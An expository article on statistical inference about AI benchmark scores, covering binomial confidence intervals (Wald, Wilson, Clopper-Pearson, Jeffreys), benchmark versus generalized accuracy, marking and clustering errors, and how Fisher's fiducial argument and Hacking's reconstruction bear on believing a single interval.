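# Valid statistical inference about AI capability and error rates

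## What a test score is evidence of

Statistical inference about an AI system uses its results on a limited set of tests to estimate how it performs beyond them. Most of those results come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A tester runs the system on the questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and reports the share that were right. That share describes only the answers the system gave on that test. Readers who take it as a measure of how good the system is at mathematics, or how often it will mishandle a customer's request, are making an inference that depends on further assumptions.

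A test score is a statistic, a number computed from data, and it changes when the data change. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions for AI agents that use a scientific simulator, reports four runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the same questions in the same set-up. The overall score had a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across runs, and the model answered 118 of the 200 questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, although its ability had not changed. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, treats an evaluation as an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate of some population quantity. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) ask what one can infer from the table that every evaluation produces, with a row for each system and a column for each question.

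### The quantity behind the score

The estimand is the unknown quantity a tester wants to estimate, and one set of results can be used to estimate several. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, takes two entries on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks from public code repositories, with success rates of 0.792 and 0.788. The first entry solved more of the 500 tasks, but someone who wants every repository to count equally has a different estimand and must reweight the results before comparing the entries. The estimand also depends on the rule for success. On another agent benchmark, tau2-bench, counting a task as solved when any one of four attempts succeeds raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over the single-attempt figure, with no change to the agents.

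Getting from the scores to the estimand takes a measurement model, meaning the assumptions that link the unknown capability or error rate to the scores observed. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gives a very general one:

$$\hat\theta_{i,s} = \theta_i^* + e_{i,s}$$

Here $\hat\theta_{i,s}$ is the measurement on question $i$ in repetition $s$, $\theta_i^*$ is the target value for that question, and $e_{i,s}$ is noise. The target is defined as the average measurement over repetitions, so the tester has to decide what counts as a repetition. In the language-model evaluations of *Measured or Real?*, rerunning a prompt gives identical answers, and a repetition means rewording the instructions and reordering the answer options. A tester who reruns one fixed prompt on a system with random output averages over the randomness in the output instead, and therefore has a different target.

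### The binomial model and three intervals

For answers marked right or wrong the usual measurement model is the binomial. It treats the $n$ questions as independent trials, gives each the same probability $p$ of a correct answer, and takes the marking to be correct. The number of correct answers $X$ then follows

$$P(X = x) = \binom{n}{x} p^x (1-p)^{n-x}.$$

For example, *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of how well agents plan under constraints, models accuracy on its 307 samples in this way.

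Suppose a system gets 18 of 20 questions right, so that the observed share is $\hat p = 0.9$. The standard error of this estimate is its standard deviation over repeated samples. Under the binomial model that is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and putting the observed 0.9 in place of the unknown $p$ gives about 0.067. A confidence interval turns this into a range. It comes from a procedure that contains the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%, provided the measurement model is right. The textbook version is the normal-approximation interval, also called the Wald interval:

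$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for } 95\%.$$

For 18 correct answers out of 20, the normal interval runs from about 0.77 to 1.03, although accuracy cannot exceed 1. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results has a nearly normal distribution. Twenty results are few for this approximation, and the distribution of the count is lopsided when accuracy is near 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports this problem on a real 20-question benchmark, in which agents spell out strings of letters by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the normal intervals extended beyond the possible range, and others shrank to a single point.

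Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate value of $p$ instead of from $\hat p$. It contains every $p$ for which $|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. (The ratio of the two sides has nearly the same distribution whatever $p$ is, which makes it an approximate pivot, the kind of quantity from which the fiducial argument also starts.) Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$, whose two solutions are the limits:

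$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

For a score of 18 out of 20, this gives an interval from 0.70 to 0.97. The interval is centred at about 0.84 instead of 0.90, and its limits can no longer fall below 0 or above 1.

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson dropped the normal approximation altogether in 1934. Their lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ solve

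$$P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

In the example, $p_L$ is the success rate at which 2.5% of tests would give a score of 18 or higher, and $p_U$ is the rate at which 2.5% would give a score of 18 or lower. The interval is 0.68 to 0.99.

### What the 95% refers to

Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. For a 20-question test, we can calculate it by adding the probabilities of the scores whose intervals contain the true rate. If a system's true rate is 0.9, the nominal 95% normal interval contains it when the system gets 14 to 19 questions right. The interval misses 0.9 when the system gets all 20 right, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to the point 1. This happens in about 12% of tests, so coverage is only about 88%. The Wilson interval contains 0.9 for every score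 from 16 to 20, which gives it a coverage of 95.7%.

Clopper and Pearson's method has 98.9% coverage in the same case. Its coverage never falls below the stated level, whatever the true rate, but its intervals are wider as a result. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, judged it too conservative for ordinary use and recommended either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for samples of 40 or fewer. A tester who must guarantee a minimum coverage might still accept the extra width.

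Coverage is how often the procedure's intervals contain $p$ over many samples. None of these percentages is the probability that $p$ lies between 0.70 and 0.97 given that the system scored 18. Clopper and Pearson themselves denied that, for any specified observed count, the interval includes $p$ with probability 0.95 or more. *Maximum Fidelity* (2013) reproduces the passage from Wilson's criticism of them.

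A Bayesian credible interval does allow the analyst to say that $p$ has a 95% probability of lying within it, but this requires assuming a prior, a probability distribution for $p$ before the test. The analyst updates the prior on the data and reports a range that holds 95% of the resulting probability. One standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, a Beta(½, ½) distribution meant to carry little information. After a score of 18 out of 20, it becomes a Beta(18.5, 2.5) distribution, and the limits tabulated by Brown and colleagues give a credible interval of 0.72 to 0.98. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, say that the two kinds of interval differ in their justification, which is the method's long-run performance for a confidence interval and coherence of belief for a credible interval. The two can therefore have nearly the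 same limits but support different statements.

| Method | 95% interval for 18 of 20 | Coverage with 20 questions if the true rate is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.77 to 1.03 | 87.6% |
| Wilson | 0.70 to 0.97 | 95.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.68 to 0.99 | 98.9% |
| Jeffreys (credible) | 0.72 to 0.98 | 95.7% |

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

So far $p$ has been "the success rate" on unspecified questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two estimands that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected accuracy on the fixed questions in one benchmark. It equals the average of $p_i$ over those questions, where $p_i$ is the chance of a correct answer to question $i$. *Beyond Benchmarks*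 (2026) uses this estimand for MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics. Generalized accuracy is the expected accuracy over the wider population of questions that the benchmark is assumed to sample.

The best estimate of both may be the same 0.9. The uncertainty is another matter, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows where the difference comes from. Miller treats the questions as random draws from a very large unseen population and splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

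$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

$\mathrm{Var}(x)$ measures how much the expected score varies from question to question, and so how much the overall score depends on which questions the benchmark includes. $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ measures how much the score varies across repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions. Both terms add uncertainty to an estimate of generalized accuracy, but only the second adds uncertainty to an estimate of benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed.

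If a system always gives the same answer to the same question and scores 18 of 20, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 0.9 and needs no interval. Its generalized accuracy is as uncertain as before, 0.70 to 0.97 by Wilson's formula, because it might have got more of another 20 questions wrong. At the other extreme, a system has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, so the two accuracies are equal and equally uncertain. A single run with 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones cannot distinguish these systems, but a second run might.

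Most systems lie somewhere in between. In one of Miller's illustrations, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is 1/6. With 100 such questions, each asked once, the standard error is 5.0 points for generalized accuracy and 4.1 for benchmark accuracy. Asking each question four times and averaging the results reduces these to 3.5 and 2.0. With more repetitions, the error for benchmark accuracy approaches zero, but the error for generalized accuracy can't fall below 2.9 points unless more questions are added.

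Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts of the variance for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. Pooling all the runs as independent binomial trials gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set. Repetition could narrow the correct interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. These figures come from one benchmark at one setting of output randomness, but they support Zhou's advice that the main reason to run a test two or three times is to measure each part of the variance.

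The binomial model assumes a single success rate, but it can hold even when some questions are harder than others. If the tester draws the questions at random and asks each one once, every draw has the same chance of producing a correct answer, which is the generalized accuracy, so the model holds. It does not hold for a fixed set of questions that differ in difficulty, where the number of correct answers varies less than the binomial formula implies. The simple standard error is therefore valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, as NIST's summary of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox* explains.

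### Errors that more data do not reduce

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions. A system that gets 1,800 of 2,000 right has the same observed share as one that gets 18 of 20, but its normal interval runs only from 0.887 to 0.913. An error in the measurement model stays the same size as questions are added, even though the interval narrows.

Marking errors can bias a test score, and adding questions doesn't remove the bias. Suppose an automatic marker rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. A system that is right 90% of the time will then pass at a rate of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.875. On 20 questions, the interval is about 27 points wide, so nobody would notice the 2.5-point gap. On 10,000 questions, the interval would be roughly 0.869 to 0.881, which excludes the true value of 0.9. Real markers can disagree enough to change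 which system ranks first. Huang reports that on AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent runs with expert labels, the experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge put GPT-4o first.

Questions that come in groups are not independent. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a system that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions about it. Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points on DROP when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when allowing for the grouping. Writing more questions about the same passages would reduce the first figure but add much less information than writing questions about new passages.

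The most serious mismatch is often between the questions on the test and the ones the tester cares about. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together suffice for inferring a model's expected error from its observed error: the test data must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. A larger test helps only with the third. If the questions leaked into the training data, the first condition fails. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) therefore distinguishes a model's score on the benchmark's own distribution from its score on an idealized clean one. Adding more leaked questions improves only the estimate of the benchmark score. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a less obvious mismatch, in which a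 benchmark consists mostly of easy questions that two models handle equally well, while the intended use involves hard ones on which they differ.

Even when the questions are perfectly sampled, the test conditions affect the score. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes a benchmark result as depending on the model, the benchmark version, the prompting protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date, so the same model can get different scores.

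As a second example, suppose a company runs an AI agent on 300 trial tasks before release and sees no failures. The normal formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only zero, as if the agent could never fail. A better formula gives an upper limit above zero, but whether that limit applies to customers' use depends on facts about the tasks and the checker that no formula includes. The 300 runs may have been ten variations on each of 30 tasks. The checker may have passed some runs that an expert would have failed. Customers may also bring harder tasks than the company tried, in which case the failure rate in the trials and the failure rate in use are different estimands.

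## How pivots and the fiducial argument support claims about an unknown rate

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how the procedure performs over many samples, but a tester usually has only one set of results from one system. After a score of 18 out of 20, the tester would like to say that there is a 95% chance that the system's accuracy lies between 0.68 and 0.99. A Bayesian can make such a statement after choosing a prior. In 1930 the British statistician Ronald Fisher proposed a way to do this without a prior and called it the fiducial argument. Zabell (1992), in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument*, calls it Fisher's one great failure, and it left the statistical mainstream soon after his death. Its premises are still useful because they are what a tester must assume before being 95% sure of a particular 95% interval.

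### Pivots

A pivot is a function of the data and the unknown parameter whose distribution is the same whatever the parameter's value. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's example uses a single measurement $x$, which follows a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The distribution of $x$ depends on $\mu$. The difference $x - \mu$, which is the error of the measurement, has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 whether $\mu$ is 3 or 3,000, so it is a pivot. Nobody can calculate the error from the data, because the formula includes $\mu$, but we know how often it takes each range of values:

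$$P(-1.96 \le x - \mu \le 1.96) = 0.95 \quad \text{for every } \mu.$$

Pivots also exist when the variance is unknown. The best known is Student's $t$, which divides the error of a sample mean by its estimated standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar x - \mu}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

For normal data, the distribution of $t = (\bar x - \mu)\sqrt n/s$ depends only on the sample size $n$. *Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference* (1935) shows that the inequality $t > t_1$ is equivalent to $\mu < \bar x - s t_1/\sqrt n$, so the two must have the same probability. Zabell traces the idea of inverting $t$ to E. J. Maskell, a biologist who worked with Fisher in the early 1920s. Maskell pointed out that replacing the usual two standard errors with limits based on percentiles of the $t$ distribution gives limits for the mean at any chosen level. Fisher later applied this to Charles Darwin's comparison of 15 pairs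 of cross-fertilized and self-fertilized plants. The mean difference in height was 20.93 eighths of an inch, with a standard error of 9.75, and the 95% limits were 0.03 and 41.83.

### Fisher's fiducial distribution

Suppose the measurement in Seidenfeld's example is 7. If $e$ is the error, then $7 = \mu + e$, so $\mu = 7 - e$. Before the measurement, $e$ had a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and Fisher keeps that distribution for $e$ after seeing the 7. Then $7 - e$ has a normal distribution with mean 7 and variance 1. This is the fiducial distribution of $\mu$, and deriving it requires no prior for $\mu$. It assigns a probability of 95% to values between 5.04 and 8.96, and about 2% to values above 9.

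The general version is in Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*. Take a statistic $T$ that varies continuously and tends to increase with the parameter $\theta$, and let $F(t;\theta)$ be the probability that $T$ is at most $t$. For each $\theta$ there is a value that $T$ exceeds in only 5% of samples. Fisher turned this relation around. For each observed $t$ there is a $\theta$ for which $t$ is exactly that value, and he called it the "fiducial 5 per cent value". The true $\theta$ lies below it only when $T$ has exceeded its 95% point, which happens in 5% of samples. Repeating this for every percentage gives a whole distribution for $\theta$, with density

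$$-\frac{\partial F(t;\theta)}{\partial \theta}.$$

In the example with one measurement, this formula again gives the normal distribution centred on 7. The general version uses $F(T;\theta)$ as its pivot. When the statistic $T$ is continuous, $F(T;\theta)$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever $\theta$ is.

Fisher's example was a correlation of 0.99 calculated from four pairs of observations. The fiducial 5% value for the true correlation is about 0.765. The true correlation can be lower than that only if the sample was one of the 5% with unusually high correlations, and Fisher wrote that "in this sense" the probability that it is lower is 1 in 20. Zabell puts a lot of weight on the phrase "in this sense". In 1930 Fisher was still describing how often a method gives a false statement, and what he proved about that frequency is not in dispute.

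Fisher wanted to avoid priors partly because of a 1917 reanalysis of his work on correlations, in which Karl Pearson and several associates used a prior of their own. Fisher complained that it turned an observed correlation of 0.600 into a reported 0.462. He also objected that a flat prior, the usual way to express ignorance, gives answers that depend on how one writes the problem. A tester who knows nothing about a system's accuracy $p$ also knows nothing about $p^2$, the chance of two correct answers in a row. A flat prior on $p$ gives a probability of 0.5 to accuracies above one half, but a flat prior on $p^2$ gives them 0.75. Fiducial limits avoid this problem because $p^2$ lies below the square of a limit exactly when $p$ lies below the limit.

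### Neyman's interval from the same pivot

The statistician Jerzy Neyman instead used pivots to justify a claim about how often an interval contains $\mu$. The error $x - \mu$ lies within 1.96 of zero exactly when $\mu$ lies within 1.96 of $x$. The interval from $x - 1.96$ to $x + 1.96$ therefore contains $\mu$ in 95% of samples. For a measurement of 7, it runs from 5.04 to 8.96. Fisher's distribution gives the same endpoints.

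In his 1937 paper, Neyman told the practical statistician to observe the data, calculate the two limits, and state that the parameter lies between them. A statistician who always does this at the 99% level will be correct about 99% of the time, even across a thousand unrelated parameters, provided that the assumed probability law is right in each case. But Neyman said that once a sample has given limits of, say, 1 and 2, the probability that the parameter lies between them is either 0 or 1, not 99%, because the parameter is a constant. He compared the statistician to the owner of a roulette bank, who knows how often the bank wins but can't tell from where the ball stopped how the gamblers have bet.

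The theories of confidence and fiducial limits looked alike at first. Clopper and Pearson (1934) introduced the exact binomial interval in a paper whose title uses both names, *The use of confidence or fiducial limits illustrated in the case of the binomial*. But Fisher had a different aim, which was to apply a frequency to a single case. He defined probability as a frequency in an imagined infinite population, but he also called it a numerical measure of rational belief. Much later, in a letter that Zabell quotes, he compared this to a die, where the frequency over all future throws gives the probability for any particular throw.

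Fisher wanted a statement about the single case, so he required the statistic to use all the information in the sample about the parameter. Neyman's definition of a confidence interval has no such requirement. A tester with 2,000 answers could discard 1,000 at random and calculate a 95% interval from the rest. The interval would have the right coverage, but it would usually be wider and could lead to a different conclusion. In 1934 Fisher accepted that such statements are true as long as readers understand them "not to be the whole truth". He also wanted all the statements about a parameter to fit into a single distribution, so that they could not contradict each other.

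Mayo (2016), in *Can't Take the Fiducial Out of Fisher*, argues that Neyman arrived at his long-run reading by trying to make sense of Fisher's limits, and points to the exact place where the stronger reading goes wrong. For a sample mean $M$ of $n$ normal measurements with standard deviation $\sigma$, the statement

$$P\left(\mu > M - 1.65\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}\right) = 0.95$$

is true while $M$ is still random. If we put the observed mean in place of $M$, nothing random remains in the brackets and the equation no longer holds. Going from the method to the single case therefore takes an extra premise.

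Modern machine learning has the same divide. Conformal prediction puts a set around a model's prediction and guarantees how often such sets contain the true outcome. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) traces the technique to the fiducial tradition and concludes that its guarantees work well as a final check before a prediction is used, but don't provide a state of belief that can be updated or carried over to new conditions. Neyman's guarantee is enough for an AI company that tests hundreds of models a year and wants few of its reported intervals to be wrong, but when the company decides whether to release one particular model, it will want something closer to what Fisher sought.

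### Hacking's route from coverage to belief

*Logic of Statistical Inference*, by the philosopher Hacking, rebuilt the fiducial argument from explicit premises. *Fiducial inference and the interpretation of confidence intervals* (Giordano, 2021) applies this reconstruction to confidence intervals. The reconstruction requires one probability, $P$, for chance, as with dice, and another, $B$, for a person's degree of belief. $C(x)$ is the interval calculated from data $x$. $D$ is the background assumption that the setup is correct. For a test score, $D$ means that the measurement model is right and the interval procedure therefore has its stated coverage.

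The *frequency principle* connects the two kinds of probability. If all you know about an event is its chance, your degree of belief should equal that chance. Someone who knows only that a coin lands heads half the time should be 50% sure of heads on the next toss.

Under the *logic of support*, degrees of belief follow the ordinary rules of probability. For example, they add up for mutually exclusive alternatives and can be conditional on evidence. Giordano regards both premises as uncontroversial, even among statisticians who reject Bayesian methods.

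The *irrelevance condition* is the assumption that seeing the particular data gives no reason to change one's confidence that the interval contains the truth. Giordano calls this assumption strong and often hard to justify.

The conclusion takes three lines, which follow the proof in Giordano's slides, *Are confidence intervals inference?*, with the assumption $D$ written out:

$$
\begin{aligned}
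B(\theta \in C(x) \mid X = x, D) &= B(\theta \in C(X) \mid D) && \text{(irrelevance condition)}\\
&= P(\theta \in C(X) \mid D) && \text{(frequency principle)}\\
&= 0.95 && \text{(how the interval was built, given } D)
\end{aligned}
$$

The lines are easiest to read from the bottom up. The last line is ordinary coverage, which Neyman would accept. In the middle line, that chance becomes a degree of belief about an interval that nobody has calculated yet. In the top line, the belief stays at 95% after the data arrive. The frequency principle can't justify this alone, because it applies only to someone who knows nothing but the chance, and the tester now also knows $x$. We need the logic of support to write conditional beliefs and set them equal.

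This conclusion is about belief, so Neyman's objection that the chance is now either 0 or 1 does not refute it. Once a coin has landed under a cup, the chance of heads is also either 0 or 1, but a person who hasn't looked can still be 50% sure of heads.

In Seidenfeld's example, the irrelevance condition is plausible if we know nothing about $\mu$, because a measurement of 7 then doesn't indicate whether the error was large or small. But if we know that $\mu$ can't be greater than 5, the interval from 5.04 to 8.96 contains only impossible values. Nobody should then believe that $\mu$ lies in it, even though the procedure still has 95% coverage.

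Every line of the derivation is also conditional on $D$. For someone who is not certain of the measurement model, the logic of support gives

$$B(\theta \in C(x) \mid x) = 0.95\,B(D \mid x) + b\,\bigl(1 - B(D \mid x)\bigr),$$

where $b$ is the belief that the interval contains the truth if the model is wrong. A tester who is 80% sure of the model can be at least 76% and at most 96% sure of the interval. Unless the tester has some idea of how the interval performs under a wrong model, nothing narrows that range. Experiments that reword test questions give good reasons to doubt the model in many evaluations.

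Hacking thought the argument worked only in some cases. His principle of irrelevance strengthens the law of likelihood, a rule for deciding which of two hypotheses the data support better, and he proved that any similar but stronger principle leads to contradiction. In *Fiducial inference then and now*, Dawid (2020) likewise finds the argument unambiguous only under very limited conditions.

### An interval that nobody should believe

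Giordano's slides use a deliberately useless interval to show how irrelevance can fail. Alongside the data, the analyst draws a random number $Z$ between 0 and 1. If $Z$ is 0.9 or less, the interval is the whole number line. Otherwise it is the single point 1337. The whole line always contains the parameter, while the single point contains it only if the parameter is exactly 1337. Coverage is therefore 90%, so the procedure meets the definition of a 90% confidence interval even though the analyst learns nothing about the parameter.

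If $Z$ is 0.95, it would be absurd to be 90% sure that the parameter is 1337. The bottom two lines of the derivation still hold, since the procedure has 90% coverage and someone who hasn't seen $Z$ should be 90% sure that the coming interval contains the parameter. But the top line is false, because once we know $Z$, we know almost for certain whether the interval contains the parameter.

Nobody would use this procedure on purpose, but the normal-approximation interval has a similar defect. If the system gets a perfect score, the interval shrinks to the single point 1, and the tester can see that this has happened. The interval then contains the true accuracy only if the system never makes a mistake on questions of this kind, and hardly anyone would be 95% sure of that after 20 correct answers.

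Giordano proposes a way to check irrelevance. The analyst simulates many data sets with known parameters, calculates the interval for each one, and trains a model to predict from the data alone whether the interval contains the truth. If the predictions succeed, belief that the interval contains the truth should depend on the data, and the stated percentage is misleading. If they succeed only slightly, the percentage may still be good enough. The analyst has to choose a range of parameter values for the simulation, which reintroduces assumptions that resemble a prior, but only for the check.

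### Large tests and the approximate pivot

To use the argument on a test score, we need a pivot that involves the success rate $p$. If the binomial model holds, the central limit theorem provides an approximate one for a large number of questions $n$:

$$\frac{\hat p - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

The pivot is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1 unless the true rate $p$ is close to 0 or 1. If a system gets 1,800 of 2,000 questions right, the approximate fiducial distribution for its accuracy is therefore centred on 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.0067. The middle 95% of this distribution is the same as the normal interval for that score, and only about 0.3% of it lies below 0.88.

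Fiducial, Bayesian and confidence limits nearly agree on a large benchmark, as long as the prior does not conflict badly with the data. Reid notes in *Distributions for Parameters* that, for a single parameter, the coverage error of Bayesian limits shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with any proper prior and like $1/n$ with the Jeffreys prior.

The approximation is much worse on a small test. With 20 questions and a true rate of 0.9, the ratio cannot exceed 1.49, whereas a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 in 2.5% of cases. The ratio reaches 1.49 when every answer is right, which happens in 12% of tests. If the true rate is 0.5, the ratio can go as high as 4.47. The ratio is therefore not a pivot, because its distribution depends on $p$.

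A large test also does not help if the measurement model gives the wrong standard error for the ratio's denominator. Allowing for questions that share a passage roughly tripled Miller's standard error on the reading benchmark DROP. If the larger figure is right, the ratio calculated with the smaller one has a standard deviation of about 3 instead of 1. It then lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in only about half of all samples, which is also how often the supposed 95% interval contains the true value.

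### Two fiducial distributions for a pass/fail count

Pass/fail counts do not give an exact pivot. Fisher's general method uses $F(T;\theta)$, which is evenly spread between 0 and 1 only if $T$ is continuous. A 20-question test has only 21 possible scores, and their probabilities change with $p$. $F$ equals 1 when the score is perfect, which happens in 12% of tests if $p$ is 0.9 but in only 1% if $p$ is 0.8. When Fisher introduced the fiducial argument in 1930, he suggested that earlier writers had missed it because they worked with counts. In 1934 he noted that discrete data allow only an inequality instead of an exact probability.

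The inequality comes from a pair of distributions. For a continuous statistic, the fiducial probability that the parameter lies below $\theta$ is the probability, calculated at $\theta$, of a result at least as high as the one observed. It does not matter whether we include the observed result itself, because any exact value has probability zero. For a count of $k$ correct answers out of $n$ it does matter, and we get two distribution functions:

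$$H_1(p) = P(X \ge k \mid p), \qquad H_2(p) = P(X \ge k+1 \mid p)$$

Thornton and Xie (2020), in *Bridging Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial inferences using confidence distributions*, use the same pair to get an interval with guaranteed coverage. To see what kind of distributions these are, we can differentiate $H_1$. It is a sum of binomial probabilities, and the derivative of each one is a difference:

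$$\frac{d}{dp}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} = n\left[\binom{n-1}{j-1}p^{j-1}(1-p)^{n-j} - \binom{n-1}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j-1}\right]$$

When we add these up from $j = k$ to $n$, the negative part of each term cancels the positive part of the next. Only the first positive part is left:

$$\frac{dH_1}{dp} = n\binom{n-1}{k-1}p^{k-1}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

This is the density of a Beta($k$, $n-k+1$) distribution, since a Beta($a$, $b$) density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Replacing $k$ with $k+1$ shows that $H_2$ belongs to a Beta($k+1$, $n-k$) distribution. (Both formulas need at least one right answer and one wrong one.)

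For 18 correct answers out of 20, the two are Beta(18, 3) and Beta(19, 2). The 2.5% point of Beta(18, 3) is the $p$ at which a score of 18 or more has a probability of 0.025:

$$190\,p^{18}(1-p)^2 + 20\,p^{19}(1-p) + p^{20} = 0.025$$

The solution is 0.683, where the three terms are about 0.020, 0.0045 and 0.0005. The 97.5% point of Beta(19, 2) is 0.988, the $p$ at which a score of 19 or more has probability 0.975 and a score of 18 or less therefore has probability 0.025. These equations define Clopper and Pearson's limits, so their interval for this score is 0.68 to 0.99. The interval takes its lower limit from the more pessimistic distribution and its upper limit from the more optimistic one.

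| Distribution for 18 of 20 | Mean | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(18, 3), lower fiducial | 0.857 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| Beta(18.5, 2.5), Jeffreys posterior | 0.881 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Beta(19, 2), upper fiducial | 0.905 | 0.75 to 0.99 |

The Bayesian distribution from the Jeffreys prior lies between the two fiducial distributions. The gap between the fiducial distributions shows how much precision is lost because the data are counts. For a system that answers 18 out of 20 questions correctly, the fiducial probability that its accuracy is above 0.8 is 0.79 under Beta(18, 3) and 0.93 under Beta(19, 2), and the fiducial argument gives no basis for choosing a value between them. At any $p$, the two distribution functions differ by the probability of getting exactly $k$ answers right. This difference is at most 0.29 for 18 out of 20 and at most 0.03 for 1,800 out of 2,000.

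The last line of Hacking's derivation now reads "at least 0.95", and so does the conclusion. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason. It also remarks that the binomial model is unusual because it is often certain to describe the data accurately. That may be true when someone draws items at random and counts the defective ones, but it is a less safe assumption for an AI benchmark, where questions can share a passage and an automatic marker can misgrade answers.

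A tester could make the pivot exact by adding a random number $U$, drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

$$V = P(X < x \mid p) + U \cdot P(X = x \mid p)$$

$V$ is evenly spread between 0 and 1 for every $p$, and inverting it gives intervals with exactly 95% coverage. But the limits then depend partly on $U$, which has nothing to do with the system, and knowing $U$ can change the coverage. A one-sided limit obtained by requiring $V$ to be at most 0.95 has coverage of at least 95% when $U$ is 0 and at most 95% when $U$ is 1, whatever the true rate. The irrelevance condition fails here for the same reason as in Giordano's example, although much less badly.

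### When the scores of earlier systems are known

Fisher first believed that the fiducial argument was valid even for someone who knew the prior distribution of the parameter. He wrote in 1930 that the fiducial and Bayesian answers would differ, but that they would answer different questions. In his example of an observed correlation of 0.99, he imagined a prior that gave a 10% probability, instead of 5%, to true correlations below 0.765. The 10% would hold among samples with an observed correlation of exactly 0.99, and the 5% among all samples. Zabell reports that Fisher later gave up this position and required that no usable prior information exist. Reid also sets aside cases with concrete prior information when comparing methods for finding a distribution for a parameter.

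AI evaluations seldom meet this requirement, because a new system usually has predecessors with published scores. For example, suppose a tester knew that accuracy varied across comparable systems according to a Beta(60, 40) distribution, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. One of these systems scores 18 out of 20. By Bayes' theorem, its accuracy has a Beta(78, 42) distribution with a mean of 0.65, and the probability that the Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.68 to 0.99 contains the true accuracy is about 23%. The procedure still covers the true accuracy in at least 95% of tests on such systems, since only about one test in 180 gives a score of 18, but the tester knows that this score is unusually high.

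If the rates of comparable systems instead followed a Beta(88, 12) distribution, with a mean of 0.88, the same score would justify more than 99.9% belief that the same interval contains the rate, but the stated confidence would still be 95%.

Real predecessors do not supply a distribution as definite as this. Fisher's example of legitimate prior knowledge was a population drawn at random from a larger collection whose make-up we know. A new model is not a random draw from the earlier models, because developers build it to be better than the last one, often with different data and training methods. The old scores therefore arguably don't count as prior information in Fisher's sense. But Hacking's derivation also requires irrelevance, which fails as soon as the data give any reason to change one's confidence, even one that nobody can quantify. If the last five versions all had accuracies near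 0.60 on thousands of questions, a score of 18 out of 20 should make a tester suspect luck or leaked questions, as well as improvement.

The interval can still be read more narrowly. Hacking's summary of his chapter *The fiducial argument* (2016) takes a fiducial probability to be the trust that a hypothesis deserves from someone who has only the given data. On that reading, 0.68 to 0.99 is the range that the 20 answers support by themselves. It is worth reporting because readers may disagree about how much the earlier systems should count. But anyone deciding how far to rely on the new system should combine the 20 answers with the evidence from earlier systems, which requires a model of how successive systems are related.

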